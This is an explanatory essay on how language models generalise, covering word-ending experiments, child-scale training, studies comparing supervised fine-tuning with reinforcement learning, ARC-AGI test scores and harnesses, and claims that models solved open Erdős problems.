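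According to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, researchers invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and had GPT-J, an open model from 2021, choose an ending for each. They compared its choices with people's and with the predictions of two established theories, one that people choose endings by applying rules and the other that they go by similarity to words they already know.

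GPT-J's choices fitted the similarity theory better, as people's do. It preferred "friquishness" because "friquish" resembles words like "selfish", and "cormasivity" because "cormasive" resembles "sensitive", which gives "sensitivity". Rules and similarity often predict the same answer, so the theories can be told apart mainly by cases where known words follow different patterns.

People and GPT-J counted known words differently. A person has something like a mental dictionary, with one entry for each word however often it comes up. GPT-J behaved as though every occurrence of a word in its training data counted separately.

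Suppose that a new adjective resembles three known ones. Two of them take "-ness" and appear 100 times each in the training text. The third takes "-ity" and appears 10,000 times. A person who generalises by similarity and counts dictionary entries will lean towards "-ness" by two to one. A learner that also generalises by similarity but counts every occurrence will lean towards "-ity" by 50 to one, because the third word is so much more common than the other two.

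Pierrehumbert concludes that language models don't think as abstractly as people do. Two noun endings are limited evidence for such a broad claim, although combining many occurrences into a single entry is a kind of abstraction. GPT-J is also old and small by current standards, and a larger model might count occurrences differently. If the finding holds more widely, a model would learn less from repeated text than from varied text, which fits Li and Webb's results with networks trained on more symbols and more examples.

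### How much language a child hears

Pierrehumbert also suggests that this difference is probably part of why language models need so much text. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words. If a token is three-quarters of a word on average, Llama 3 was trained on over 100,000 times as many words as the child heard. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give about five.

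Even a thousandth of Llama 3's data, the fraction in Benson-Tilsen's prediction, would be more than 100 times what the 13-year-old has heard.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another. At the 13-year-old's average rate, 10 million words is about 16 months of listening. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that models may go through the text ten times and that the rules don't limit computing power. The challenge is therefore a fair test of whether more computation can make up for less data, as Sutskever's remark about human neurons would suggest.

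The challenge only loosely resembles how children learn language. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the text in the first edition was language a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The second edition raised the share to 70%. But *BabyBabelLM* also cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children doesn't consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German.

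*Baby Scale* (2026) comes closer to real childhood by training models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children between six months and three years old. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they improved more slowly than models trained on synthetic text. Results also varied a good deal between children's transcripts, partly because of how the people around each child talked and responded.

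The tests are narrow compared with what children can do. Many use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and check whether the model finds the grammatical one more probable. A model could match a child on these tests and still be unable to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Small models have learned a fair amount of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters, but this doesn't show that they have learned language as a child does.

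### Could evolution or the senses make up the difference?

Comparing models with children by the number of words they learn from may be unfair to the models, because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) quotes the organisers' hope, still largely unmet, that BabyLM will show which of these factors matter, including images, interaction and innate biases about language.

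*Baby Scale* gives some support to the idea that the senses matter. Its models were weaker on meaning than on grammar, possibly because a transcript records what someone said about a ball but not the ball itself. However, the synthetic text that gave better results had no pictures either, so the lack of pictures can't be the whole explanation. Children born blind also learn to talk without hearing vastly more speech than other children. They still have touch and people who respond to them, but their example suggests that sight is unlikely to account for most of a 100,000-fold difference.

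Evolution is a stronger candidate, and people often say that pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. But evolution can't have supplied anything like a training corpus. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Fifteen trillion tokens take up tens of terabytes, tens of thousands of times as much. Whatever people inherit must be compact, such as a way of learning, or some expectations about which rules are likely.

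Even a small amount of inherited information could greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as a hint about the kind of rule did for the machine with ten objects. If evolution gave people a few such hints about objects, other minds and language, they might need far fewer examples than a learner without them. The human advantage would then be partly an inherited inductive bias, as Ilievski and colleagues suggest. Sutskever would also be right to look for a better way of learning, but wrong if he thinks it must be completely general.

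Neither explanation helps much with the chess-player results. Evolution could not have prepared people for facts about Presley's chess, and a list of sentences gave them nothing to see or touch. Llama 3 had already been trained on far more language than any person encounters when Han and McClelland fine-tuned it. The fine-tuned models still needed more than three times as many rounds as people did to learn eight statements, and then couldn't reverse them. When the same statements were in the prompt, the models learned them faster than people did, so at least part of their weakness lies in how training stores new facts in the weights.

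## Does later training or extra computation add generalisation?

Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models could repeat statements about chess players but not reverse them. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce text it is given. People who expect later training to add generalisation usually mean RL post-training instead, and many also expect a lot from extra computation when the model is used.

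### Imitation, and trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on worked solutions. It raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so the model learns to reproduce those solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model on its own attempts, making any that reach the right answer more likely, whatever method they use.

Imitation can teach accidental details along with the method. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute SFT's weaker generalisation to the rewards it implicitly gives. If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of p, SFT pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5, so the model changes most where the solution is least like what it would have written. Wu and colleagues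 multiply each push by p, which reduces these two to 0.0099 and 0.25. The change takes one line of code and improved results on difficult mathematics and programming tests. It presumably also makes it harder to teach a model anything to which it gives a very low probability.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL directly in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained the 11-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 with SFT so that it would answer in the right format, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

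One task was a card game in which the player must make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each number once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, a rule given in the prompt. For example, a two, a three, a five and a king make 24 as 2 × (10 + 5 − 3) under the training rule and as 13 + 5 + 2 × 3 under the test rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then tested on relative directions such as "slightly right". Further tests kept the rules the same but changed the colour of the cards or used streets from different cities.

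| What changed between training and test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of picture cards (cards as text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Value of picture cards (cards as images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Words for directions (streets as text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Words for directions (streets as images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
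| New York to other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

More SFT made the models much worse. On direction words, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, presumably because the model kept answering with compass points. RL raised the scores for new card values by only about three points, so its main advantage in the card game was that it lowered performance less than SFT did. The gains on new colours and new cities are better evidence that RL added something. But the jump to 77.8% is less certain, because all three figures in that row are multiples of one eighteenth, so the test may have contained as few as 18 routes.

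RL also depended on the stage before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, RL failed completely, because the model's rambling answers contained nothing that a program could score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, RL couldn't undo the damage. RL helped more when the model could try again after learning that an answer was wrong. It improved accuracy under the new card values by about half a percentage point with one round of checking, and by six percentage points with ten rounds.

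Later papers attribute SFT's poor generalisation more to how researchers had used it than to the method itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) points out that the training prompts had always contained the same instructions. A model can ignore an instruction that never changes, which is a shortcut like the ones Li and Webb removed by adding variety. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that Chu and colleagues had trained without long written reasoning, and that training in another well-known comparison had stopped early.

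RL still seems to have an advantage on some longer problems. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate step-by-step solutions, which should have suited SFT well. SFT did well on problems of the sizes used in training but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better. So the choice of method can matter even when the examples are good, although "SFT memorises, RL generalises" is too simple.

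### How much was there already?

RL might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models try each problem many times. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure known as pass@k.

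Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. During one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

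Lucky guesses could explain some of this. The researchers used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. After excluding one unclear case, they found that the original model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six hardest AIME problems it got right. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing doesn't work because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

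An answer that turns up once in 200 attempts is useful only to someone who can check all 200. RL did improve results for someone who asks only once, and responding correctly to a new case usually means responding correctly the first time. But it apparently did so by using many attempts in training to reduce the number needed in use, rather than by adding reasoning that the pretrained model lacked. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve with any number of attempts, through methods learned from the stronger model.

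Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found something similar with commands such as "jump twice and turn left", which a model has to turn into a list of actions. On commands that needed longer lists than any in training, their best RL-trained model was right 23.9% of the time on one attempt, compared with 11.0% after SFT alone. With ten attempts, the figures were 24.4% and 23.8%. On other tests, wrong answers contained more sequences common in the training data after SFT than after RL. RL had mostly reduced the models' bias towards familiar sequences over correct ones they could already produce.

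Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change their result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that it does, and that prolonged RL can find strategies that the original model doesn't find even in a very large number of attempts. Repeated failure can't prove that a model would never succeed. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row might still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, though for practical purposes a model that succeeds so rarely can hardly do the task.

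NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of training steps, and that performance sometimes got worse. To fix this, NVIDIA proposes having the model make more attempts at each problem during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting point, in this case with a curriculum, which usually means giving it problems in order of difficulty.

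### Two known skills in a new order

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary mathematics problems because nobody knows which relevant skills a model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used artificial functions that change strings of letters. They concluded that a model can learn new skills in RL by combining old ones.

For example, let f reverse a string and let g double its first letter, so f("cat") is "tac" and g("cat") is "ccat". Suppose a model has learned the two functions only separately. To find f(g("cat")), it must first work out "ccat" and then reverse it to get "tacc". Applying f first would give "ttac" instead. RL on such problems reuses f and g, which the model had already learned. It may teach the model to start with the inner function and pass each result to the next, which would work for any other pair of functions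 too.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 functions of this kind. They trained models on some combinations and tested them on new combinations of functions seen in training.

| Combination | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Two functions, seen in training | 91% | 99% |
| Two functions, new combination | 30% | 67% |
| Three functions, seen in training | 83% | 98% |
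| Three functions, new combination | 22% | 55% |

A new combination of two functions involves no more steps than a familiar one, so the fall in accuracy from 91% to 30% must be due to its newness. This drop, Δ in Zhao's equation, was 61 percentage points after SFT and 32 after RL. The later training stage therefore added a good deal of compositional generalisation, although the model still got a third of the new pairs wrong.

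RL also seems to have helped the models break combinations into their parts. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on single functions. Models trained with RL scored 43.7 percentage points higher than those trained with SFT alone. The SFT-only models may have learned each chain mostly as a whole.

The benefit extends from strings of letters to mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of these chains after RL on pairs, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

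Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested whether models trained with RL learn new structures or just longer versions of old ones. They used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and also forms of expression they hadn't seen. The models learned balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and stayed weak at forms such as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the calculation is on the right. A possible reason is that a model writing from left to right must write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

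### What has to be there first

In these experiments, RL worked much better if the model already had the component skills. When Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 functions out of SFT but included them in RL, accuracy on new combinations of three fell from 55% to 36%.

Having the individual skills isn't enough for generalisation either. Kong and colleagues started with a model that got 4.8% of unfamiliar four-function chains right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while training the same starting model on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

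He and colleagues found the same imbalance with operations on lists and other ways of storing data. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Practice on sequences also improved performance on single operations, but practice on single operations did little for performance on sequences.

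Small errors add up over a long sequence, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. On tasks that branch and rejoin, models that were nearly perfect on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on whole tasks as the tasks got longer. He and colleagues explain that a long task leads to situations that are rare or absent in single-step training, so a low error rate in that training is weak evidence of the error rate in those situations. This is another case of distribution shift, within a single task.

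In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the earlier SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL gave no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' claim.

Kong and colleagues' theory helps to explain why RL might fail to start. Suppose a useful step, such as passing on an intermediate result, occurs in a fraction q of the model's attempts. The signal that makes it more common is proportional to

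q × (1 − q) × (success rate with the step − success rate without it)

If the model never takes the step, q is zero and so is the signal, however useful the step would be. If the model takes it once in 1,000 attempts, the signal is about 250 times weaker than if it takes it half the time. Ordinary pretraining text contains many multi-step calculations, so q may sometimes be high enough without special examples, which could explain why the studies disagree.

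An experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% when RL was used without preparation. Brief SFT on composed examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the set of functions, and RL then raised it to 50–61% with half the training budget.

RL has helped least with problems that need more than a new combination of known skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after RL, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed problems that combined two of them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. He and colleagues also saw only modest gains on tasks that required skills absent from training, such as working in several dimensions.

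Together, the studies support a limited version of the claim that generalisation can be added later. RL can teach a model to combine skills in ways it hasn't practised, which is also much of what people do with what they have learned. There is much less evidence that RL can teach the skills themselves. But the studies used fairly small models and short training runs, and the companies that train the largest models publish little about their methods.

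### The ARC tests

For the largest models, the ARC tests are one of the best public records of progress on unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid. In a made-up example, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes, and the second contains only the one with a hole in it, now coloured red. The solver has to work out that the hole matters, not the shape's size or position. People find such puzzles manageable. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

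ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). This setup resembles the experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the familiar cues from a video game. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize counts how many actions a player needs, so a system can't do well just by trying everything.

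| Test | System and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at the launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider-adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 99.9% |

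All the named systems are OpenAI's. The 95.0% figure comes from the company's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Extra computation at the time of use partly explains such gains. Users can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same model at different levels of reasoning. Scores typically rise with longer reasoning and then level off, so a given model can't reach every solution this way.

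### What a model remembers between moves

A harness is the software around a model. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A person playing under these conditions would forget everything between moves except what they had written down. The provider-adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

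OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

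The adapter didn't give Astra more computation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817, while the standard run cost about $26,000. Where Astra found a solution with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 percentage points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. On these games, being able to build on earlier reasoning mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. A model that has to work out a game's rules repeatedly wastes much of its computation and can easily lose a rule it had already found.

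### Why the scores rose

The harness can explain only part of the improvement. Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the standard harness, so that difference of 55 percentage points must come from the models. The adapter accounts for the remaining 37 points. TNW admits that its own coverage, like much of the other reporting, compared Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) to Sol's score without it (7.8%), which overstated the new model's advance. If Sol's score had also tripled on ARC Prize's games, it would have been about 23%.

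It is also unclear whether the adapter added any ability or only removed a handicap. Going by ARC Prize's description, it gives a model no information about the games, and people automatically remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the score with the adapter seems a fair measure of what Astra can do. But because the adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize treats it that way.

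Another possible explanation is that developers trained their models for this kind of test. Astra can't have memorised the games, because ARC Prize hasn't published the ones it used for these scores. But the format was well known by September 2026. A company could have built thousands of similar games and used them for RL, so that each test game would be a new combination of familiar parts. In Chollet's terms, the games would be new to the system but not to its developer. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI did this, because it doesn't publish its training data.

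The launch results of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for this explanation. Models had already improved greatly at the grid puzzles, yet the best of them scored 0.50% on the games. Whatever they had learned about finding hidden rules in grids carried over very poorly, although forgetting their earlier reasoning may also have held them back. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7%. Such a rapid rise after a test becomes public is consistent with developers preparing for it, but also with models getting better at everything.

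Preparation can't fully explain Astra's performance, because it still has to work out how each game works. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, for which it developed its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra's rules for a game are created generalisations, since nobody gave them to it. But its speed may owe a lot to earlier learning, as with people who pick up a new video game quickly.

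In a statement OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently Astra learns to solve them. He also said that Astra had in effect reached human level on this benchmark. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

Kamradt's judgement seems right about games of this kind. A test could separate a general ability to adapt from preparation for a known format only if no developer had seen that kind of test when the model was trained, and if the harness let the model remember its own reasoning. The March score came before developers could prepare for the public version, but the harness handicapped the models. Astra's scores came after developers had had months to prepare.

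## Can language models form new concepts?

Astra worked out the rules of ARC Prize's games for itself, but the games' designers already knew those rules. Scientists and mathematicians sometimes form a concept that nobody had before, such as energy or the gene, and others then use it on problems its inventor never considered. If language models can't do this, people will have to keep supplying new ideas, though some argue that new ideas are rarely needed.

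### Physics without angular momentum

While discussing his views on AI timelines, Benson-Tilsen suggested a test of whether a model can form a new concept. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from the training text but leave in momentum and rotation. They would then give the trained model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. He said correct answers would surprise and impress him.

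Angular momentum measures how much an object is moving around a point. If the object is at position (x, y) and has momentum (p, q), it is

L = xq − yp

An object's angular momentum, L, stays constant if the only force on the object points towards or away from the central point, as with a comet and the sun. So a comet that is three times as far from the sun at its farthest point as at its nearest moves a third as fast there.

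Benson-Tilsen contrasted this with "smaller than a microwave and also red". He guessed that a model could already learn that concept from two lists of objects, but the concept only joins two familiar properties. He also wouldn't be impressed by a new mathematical definition by itself. A short program could print a long list of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be new and useful.

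Someone replied that a near-future reasoning model would probably pass the test. They expected that, given several problems where angular momentum applied, the model would identify the recurring combination of position and momentum. Benson-Tilsen answered that he wouldn't be very surprised by this, and that his own example was confused and underspecified.

Finding the formula is indeed fairly easy. There are ten ways to multiply two of the quantities x, y, p and q, counting squares. If each product can be added, subtracted or left out, there are 29,524 possible formulas, ignoring changes of overall sign. A computer could quickly test them all on data from several elliptical orbits and find that only L stays constant in every orbit. But somebody has to decide to look for a constant quantity and to build it from these four. The concept also includes much more than the formula. It explains why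 a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms, and physicists later extended it to particles that don't rotate in any ordinary sense.

It's also hard to say what the researchers should delete. Benson-Tilsen found that people had worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation that now defines it. This left him unsure whether he had meant to delete the cross product too, or what a model's failure without it would show. Kepler's law of 1609, that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, is another way of saying that the planet's angular momentum is constant. Including this law in the training data gives a model part of the concept, but a model trained without it may fail because it lacks information about planets. Benson-Tilsen now thinks that most concepts have long and scattered histories like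 this.

Training a model only on texts from before a discovery would avoid the problem of choosing what to delete. But far less old text exists than today's models need, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

### Combination or a separate ability

Another participant in the discussion thought that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people have better concepts to draw on, search through them more efficiently, and combine them faster. On this view, current models have roughly the tools of a moderately clever person. They mainly lack the habit of noticing when their thinking is superficial and the persistence to carry out long plans, and more varied training should supply both.

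Benson-Tilsen strongly disagreed. He said that differences between people reveal little about what human intelligence consists of, because nearly all children have nearly all of it. If every child can form concepts, comparing clever people with less clever ones won't reveal how any of them do it.

In a separate debate, one participant argued that a new concept is useless to a mind that can't immediately plan with it. An animal has to eat an unfamiliar fruit to learn what it is and whether it's good, but a person who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good square before playing a game. The participant considered this a distinct ability that animals lack. The opponent replied that animals have no language in which to hear the rules, and that people's better concepts come mainly from accumulated culture.

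The two positions are closer than they seem. L itself combines two products and a subtraction, and mathematicians build all their definitions from earlier ones. But there are far too many combinations to try. Someone with 1,000 concepts can choose five of them in about eight trillion ways, even before deciding how to connect them. So the disagreement is about how a learner finds the few combinations worth having, and whether training can teach this.

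If it can, models should succeed first where they can check ideas quickly and reliably. Benson-Tilsen has since moved a little in this direction. He now finds it plausible that models will partly form some concepts, because fast feedback may be enough for part of the process. He would still be surprised if they produced many concepts as interesting and useful as people's.

One participant proposed a practical standard, that a concept should be substantially adopted in a research field or industry. For example, it might appear in a widely cited paper, or more than 10% of the people there might use it. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed. Adoption is easier to check than understanding, but it is slow, and good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years.

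### Self-play in Go and chess

The clearest case of people adopting a machine's ideas comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and came to prefer some that people hadn't played. Professionals have since adopted moves from AlphaGo and its successors. For example, they now often invade a corner very early in the game, which teachers used to discourage.

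Players already knew the corner invasion, so only the judgement that it works so early was new. They also had to find the reasons for themselves, because the program gave only moves and estimates of who was winning. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a related program that had taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns more typical of its games than of people's, and used these to choose puzzles for four grandmasters. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's moves. This suggests that AlphaZero had formed something people could learn, although researchers had to extract it.

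These programs show that a neural network can create useful generalisations without human examples, though they aren't language models. Go and chess suit this unusually well because the rules give a definite winner and a computer can play practice games quickly. Mathematics is similar in that a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

### Claims of discovery

Some announcements have overstated what was new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant he personally didn't know of a solution.

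In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model started with much of the relevant knowledge, and it's hard to tell how much it added. Even on Anthropic's account, this is a discovery about nature, which needn't involve a new concept.

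Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from unpublished AI papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be especially strict about their own questions.

### Open problems from Erdős

Open problems are a better test than announcements, provided somebody chooses them in advance and reports the failures. Bloom picked 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), all of them open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help, within limits of $300 and 72 hours.

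GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other recent models solved none. After further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra had solved five in total.

| Subject of the problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
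| Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The proof about trees shows what a new solution can consist of. A tree is a connected network with no loops. Ten separate triangles have 30 points and 30 links but contain no four-point tree, because each triangle has only three points. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that any network with 30 points and 31 links contains every four-point tree. Their general conjecture is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree of k points.

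Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the points and counts the links from the first point in each. Every point comes first equally often, so the average of these counts is the average number of links per point. A step-by-step argument then shows that if some tree of k points is missing, this average can't exceed k − 2, which is what the conjecture requires. Orderings and counting one thing in two ways are both familiar tools, but Astra found the right thing to count, which nobody had managed in over 60 years. This looks much more like a brilliant combination of familiar ideas than a new concept.

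In the problem about sums, Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two work, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. In 1931 he suspected that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any such fraction, using grids of numbers with special properties. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in space, and found that more natural. So the model produced the answer and a person reframed it, though lattices are an old concept as well.

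Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. They also point out that their benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, which is often the harder part of research.

An earlier result raised the same issue. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) writes that the problem had seemed to need a major new idea, and that such an idea from an AI "would have been disturbing". The paper proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. This measure resembles Chollet's generalisation difficulty because both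 count only what existing knowledge doesn't supply.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later arrived at the same central approach without internet access, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026). This suggests the idea was within reach for a model that had read enough mathematics. But an idea can still be new when two people reach it independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

### The 722 manuscripts

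On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the results reportedly came from one agent answering one prompt, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

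An OpenAI representative said the company had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted stressed that its involvement didn't amount to validation.

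Many of the proofs have Lean versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through this release. Outright errors in some papers therefore don't cast much doubt on the model's ability to solve open problems.

It is less clear whether people can learn anything from the proofs. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. A Lean check doesn't solve this problem. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, but Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that its Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to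 mathematics does not add up*. So mathematicians can be confident that a statement is true without having the explanation they wanted.

### A strange new code

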